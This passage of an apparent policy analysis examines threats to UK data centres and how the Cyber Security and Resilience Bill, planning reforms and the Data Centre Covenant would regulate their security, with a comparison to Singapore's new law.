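| **Any attacker would be an extreme right-wing, left-wing, anarchist or single-issue terrorist** | Likely | 55–75% |
| **Islamist terrorists currently intend to attack data centres** | Unlikely | 25–39% |
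| **Data centre staff could pose an insider threat** | Realistic possibility | 40–54% |

The first of these figures concerns whether terrorists could have the intention to attack, and several others describe what an attack would look like if one happened. None of them is the chance of an attack. If that chance were 1 per cent in a given year, the "highly likely" judgement would put the chance of a simple attack by one person or a small cell at between 0.76 and 0.9 per cent.

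The only British case Pool Re cites is an alleged al-Qaeda plot in 2007 against Telehouse Europe, a London data centre where many networks connect. According to press reports at the time, the plotters seemed to want to get inside, "possibly to blow it up". Pool Re lists the case as evidence of both intent and capability, but it is weak evidence of capability because the plot never became an attack and, as Pool Re notes, its exact nature remains unclear.

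The assessment uses evidence up to 26 January 2026, so it predates Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres, the American shooting and firebombing in April, and the cyber attack on French refrigeration. The Iranian strikes required a state's weapons, so they are little guide to what a small cell in Britain could do. But they made data centres much better known as targets, which could affect the assessment's judgements about intent.

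### State-backed sabotage and cyber attacks

A missile attack on a British data centre would be an attack on a member of NATO, so in peacetime a hostile state is much more likely to use hackers or hired saboteurs. In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, had worked with Russia's Wagner Group over a messaging app and recruited other men for the attack. In October 2025, a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

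Attacks involving states can be simple. In the Leyton case, a foreign state directed an attack that used a very simple method. Pool Re considers states mainly as a source of cyber attacks, and judges it highly likely that seriously disrupting a data centre by computer would take enough skill to require a state or a group with state support. This is plausible for a well-run data centre, but the attack on French refrigeration, which France blamed on an Iranian military unit, needed only fairly simple methods.

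The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, dealt with 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. It rated 18 of them highly significant and linked a substantial share of its cases to states or highly capable criminal groups. The figures show a growing cyber threat to Britain, but they cover the whole economy and count only incidents that reached the NCSC, so they do not measure how often attackers target the country's data centres.

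### What critical infrastructure status does

When the government designated data centres as CNI, it promised operators a dedicated team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the security agencies and better coordination with the emergency services during an incident. The designation itself gives operators no new legal duties. The government acknowledges in its policy paper that there are "currently no minimum requirements" for data centres' cyber security or operational resilience.

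The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 already impose duties on large cloud providers, as digital services, and on hospitals, as health services. A company that rents out data-centre space, power and cooling has no equivalent duties for its building. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will require precautions against attacks at places open to the public where 200 or more people may gather, but few data centres fit that description.

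Operators can also follow guidance from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on physical and personnel security. Its data centre guidance, produced with the NCSC, covers location, ownership, the perimeter, the server halls, the rooms where networks connect, staff, suppliers and cyber security. It deals with these together, which is useful against attacks that combine hacking with physical access. The guidance is voluntary unless a customer or insurer requires it.

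In protective security, barriers should delay an intruder for longer than guards take to respond, counting from the moment of detection. Suppose a fence delays someone for one minute, a building door for three and an inner door for another three. If sensors detect the intruder at the fence, guards have seven minutes. If the first alarm is on the inner door, they have three. Detecting intruders earlier can therefore help as much as building a stronger wall, and it often costs less.

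### Which data centres the Bill would cover

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would amend the 2018 regulations to make data centres an essential service. It would cover data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the data centre solely for its own needs. Rated IT load is the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation.

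A small number of AI racks is enough to reach these thresholds. At 140 kW per rack, as in Microsoft's recent sites, seven racks draw almost 1 MW and about 71 draw 10 MW. The rules would therefore cover practically any building designed for large AI models, whoever owns it.

A power threshold is easy to check, but it can miss small sites that are very important. The policy paper uses the 2022 failure of the London hospitals' data centres to explain why regulation is necessary. But a hospital's own data centre would almost certainly fall below 10 MW, so the new duties would probably not apply to it, although the hospital has duties as a health service.

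An amendment from Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, would have let the communications regulator, Ofcom, bring a data centre of any size under the rules if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The amendment, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have had Ofcom consider who the site's customers were and how closely it was connected to other essential services. This would have matched the rules more closely to the possible harm, but small operators would have found it harder to predict whether they were covered. The government's version instead allows the scope to be changed later.

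The Bill would cover data centres that serve the government, except those that the intelligence agencies run or that handle "secret" or "top secret" government data. Ofcom is therefore least likely to supervise the sites whose military use could make them lawful targets in a war, although the government can impose its own security rules on them.

### What Ofcom and ministers could do

Ofcom would be the day-to-day regulator. Operators would have to register with it within three months of designation and tell it about significant changes. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, and enter and inspect buildings. If an operator broke the rules, Ofcom could order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while the breach continued. The Bill, as introduced in November 2025, set the maximum fine for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide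 turnover, whichever was higher.

Ministers would write the detailed regulations. The policy paper gives this role to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but the government reorganised its departments in July 2026. According to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), the cyber security team moved to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The newsletter also refers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Technology, but does not specify which of the two will oversee data centre regulation with Ofcom. The split could matter if one department promotes building AI sites and another sets their security rules.

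### Reporting an incident

An operator would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the first notice would contain only basic facts, and the NCSC would also receive the reports. Under such rules, a regulator would have heard about the March outage at Amazon's Gulf sites before the company publicly confirmed the drone strikes.

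Customers might have to wait longer for notice. Business Quarter reports that the duty to identify and inform affected customers begins after the operator submits its full report, which could be three days into the incident. A customer would notice a complete outage immediately but might not know whether to wait or start moving its data. When damage is spreading, as it did in Bahrain, the remaining copy of the data may be lost before the notice arrives. The rules don't prevent operators from warning customers sooner.

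Criminals could also imitate such warnings. The email company Exclaimer, which profits from this concern, found that 46 per cent of 1,000 British adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Operators could reduce the problem by agreeing with customers in advance on a second way to check a warning, such as calling a known telephone number.

### Does the Bill cover physical attacks?

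The Bill covers physical incidents more clearly in its reporting duties than in its preventive duties. An operator would have to take proportionate measures against risks to the "network and information systems" its service relies on. These systems include the computers that control cooling, power and door locks. A minister who introduced the Bill in the Lords said it aimed to ensure that data centres "take steps to secure their networks", according to Westminster Brief.

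The wording does not exclude physical threats. The 2018 regulations define a risk as any reasonably identifiable event that could harm the security of the systems, and a fire in a control room could do that. The Bill's definition of a data centre service also includes electricity supply, cooling and security systems. But a fire or drone could destroy customers' servers as well as the landlord's own systems. The European Union's NIS2 directive is clearer, since it explicitly requires operators to protect the physical surroundings of their systems.

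The Bill sets different reporting rules for data centres than for other essential services. Data centre operators would have to report any incident with a significant effect on the continuity of the service, even if it did not affect a network. They would also have to report near misses that could have had such an effect. The table applies the policy paper's wording to several examples, some of which Ofcom or a court might interpret differently.

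| Event | Would the operator have to report it? | Would the Bill require protection against it? |
|---|---|---|
| **An intruder changes the cooling settings remotely** | Yes, if the effect is or could have been significant | Yes |
| **A heatwave overwhelms the chillers** | Yes, if it significantly disrupts the service or could have | Partly, because overheating threatens the operator's systems |
| **Arson cuts the power but generators keep the site running** | Possibly, as a near miss | Partly, but with no set amount of backup power |
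| **A drone hits a server hall** | Yes | Unclear, and there is no explicit standard |
| **An employee lets a saboteur into the building** | Yes, if the effect is or could have been significant | Yes for access-control systems, less clearly for guards and walls |

Later regulations could fill much of this gap. The policy paper says they may require stronger physical and cyber resilience. They could, for example, require fire separation between server halls or regular tests of backup power. Until ministers publish the regulations, it will be unclear how much physical protection the new law requires.

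Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing near misses from the definition of a data centre incident. Operators would then file fewer reports and would not have to judge what might have happened. But near misses, such as the attack on the French blood service, can reveal a weakness before it causes harm, and other sites with the same equipment may have the same weakness.

### Suppliers, AI incidents and emergency shutdowns

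The Bill changed as it went through Parliament. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that in August 2026 the government considered new measures for essential services, including a ban on buying from risky suppliers. Such a ban could reduce the risk of tampering with hardware before delivery. It could also lengthen repairs if it excluded a maker of transformers or switchgear, which are already scarce.

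On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations would set out the details. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* also reports a plan to share information abroad only with European Economic Area countries, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. There is good reason to restrict who sees incident reports, because they describe what failed and could help an attacker. But the restriction could also delay warnings to other countries that use the same equipment.

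Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron went much further and proposed "last-resort powers" to order data centres or widely used AI systems to shut down. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to set up secure communications with the government, hold regular exercises and install equipment that let them obey an order. Failing to do so could lead to up to two years in prison. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

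A tested way to shut down a data centre safely would also be useful in a fire or a cooling failure. But attackers could target the channel for sending shutdown orders, and someone who could forge an order might stop many sites at once. A sudden shutdown of several large campuses could also disturb the grid. Both problems would be smaller if staff at the site had to confirm each order and then reduced power in stages.

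The Bill would also regulate companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use through smart appliances. Westminster Brief's record of the Lords debate lists protecting the grid as one reason. Data centres will pose a similar risk if operators let outside companies adjust their power use, since one false command to a 500 MW campus could have the same effect as commands to hundreds of thousands of appliances.

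### When the duties would start

The Bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December. The two Houses must agree on the text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent and become law.

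Even then, the duties will not begin immediately. They need further regulations, and MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the duties in stages and consult on technical thresholds. Meanwhile, developers are designing campuses for 2030. They can add a reporting procedure at any time, but once construction has started, it becomes very expensive to move a building farther from its neighbour or divide a shared cooling system. Developers therefore have good reason to follow the NPSA's guidance before regulation requires it.

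### Planning permission and the Data Centre Covenant

The government has also made data centres easier to build. In England, councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres when they decide planning applications. Developers can instead ask to use the system for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a government minister decides. Clark and colleagues report that the government has published a draft policy statement with the criteria for those decisions.

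These reforms mainly concern where and how quickly companies can build, and security has a smaller place in planning. The December 2024 version of England's national planning framework told councils to anticipate malicious threats, especially where crowds gather, and to use advice from the police and other agencies. This general policy gives a council grounds to ask about a data centre's layout, but it doesn't set a security standard for data centres. The planning stage is the cheapest time to change a data centre's distance from a public road or the position of its transformers.

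The Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 offers developers more direct incentives. Projects that the government considers strategic can get faster grid connections if they pass five tests, which cover electricity costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and national security. The Covenant is voluntary, so developers that do not want the benefits can ignore the tests. HM Treasury calls the fifth test "Strengthen Britain's security", but its introduction discusses security mainly as having enough computing capacity in Britain, rather than protecting buildings against attack.

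Some of the other tests could also make sites more resilient. Developers should support a reliable and flexible electricity system and reduce their use of public water, for example with closed cooling loops. They should prefer British suppliers, which might shorten supply chains and make tampering easier to detect, although the stated purpose of this preference is to help industry.

Projects classed as "exceptionally strategic" may run on their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. This would protect them from a fire like the one at North Hyde, but they would depend on a gas supply. A campus that kept its turbines after connecting to the grid would have two independent sources of power, as long as its fuel supply and switchgear did not share a weakness with the grid connection.

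### How Singapore's law differs

Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that Singapore moved faster than the UK, and that its parliament had passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill by 7 October 2026. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences. The law covers security, resilience and energy efficiency together, while the UK splits them between its own Bill, planning rules and a voluntary covenant. Singapore's regulator can fine a company up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 per cent of its turnover in the country, and operators may also face action if they fail to deliver promised economic benefits.

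The British fines could be larger, because 4 per cent of a global cloud company's worldwide turnover would usually be much more than 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore. But a licence can give a regulator influence before an incident, because the regulator can attach conditions to it. Singapore can also supervise its few dozen sites closely, whereas Ofcom would have to oversee many more, from small server halls in London to campuses that use hundreds of times as much power.
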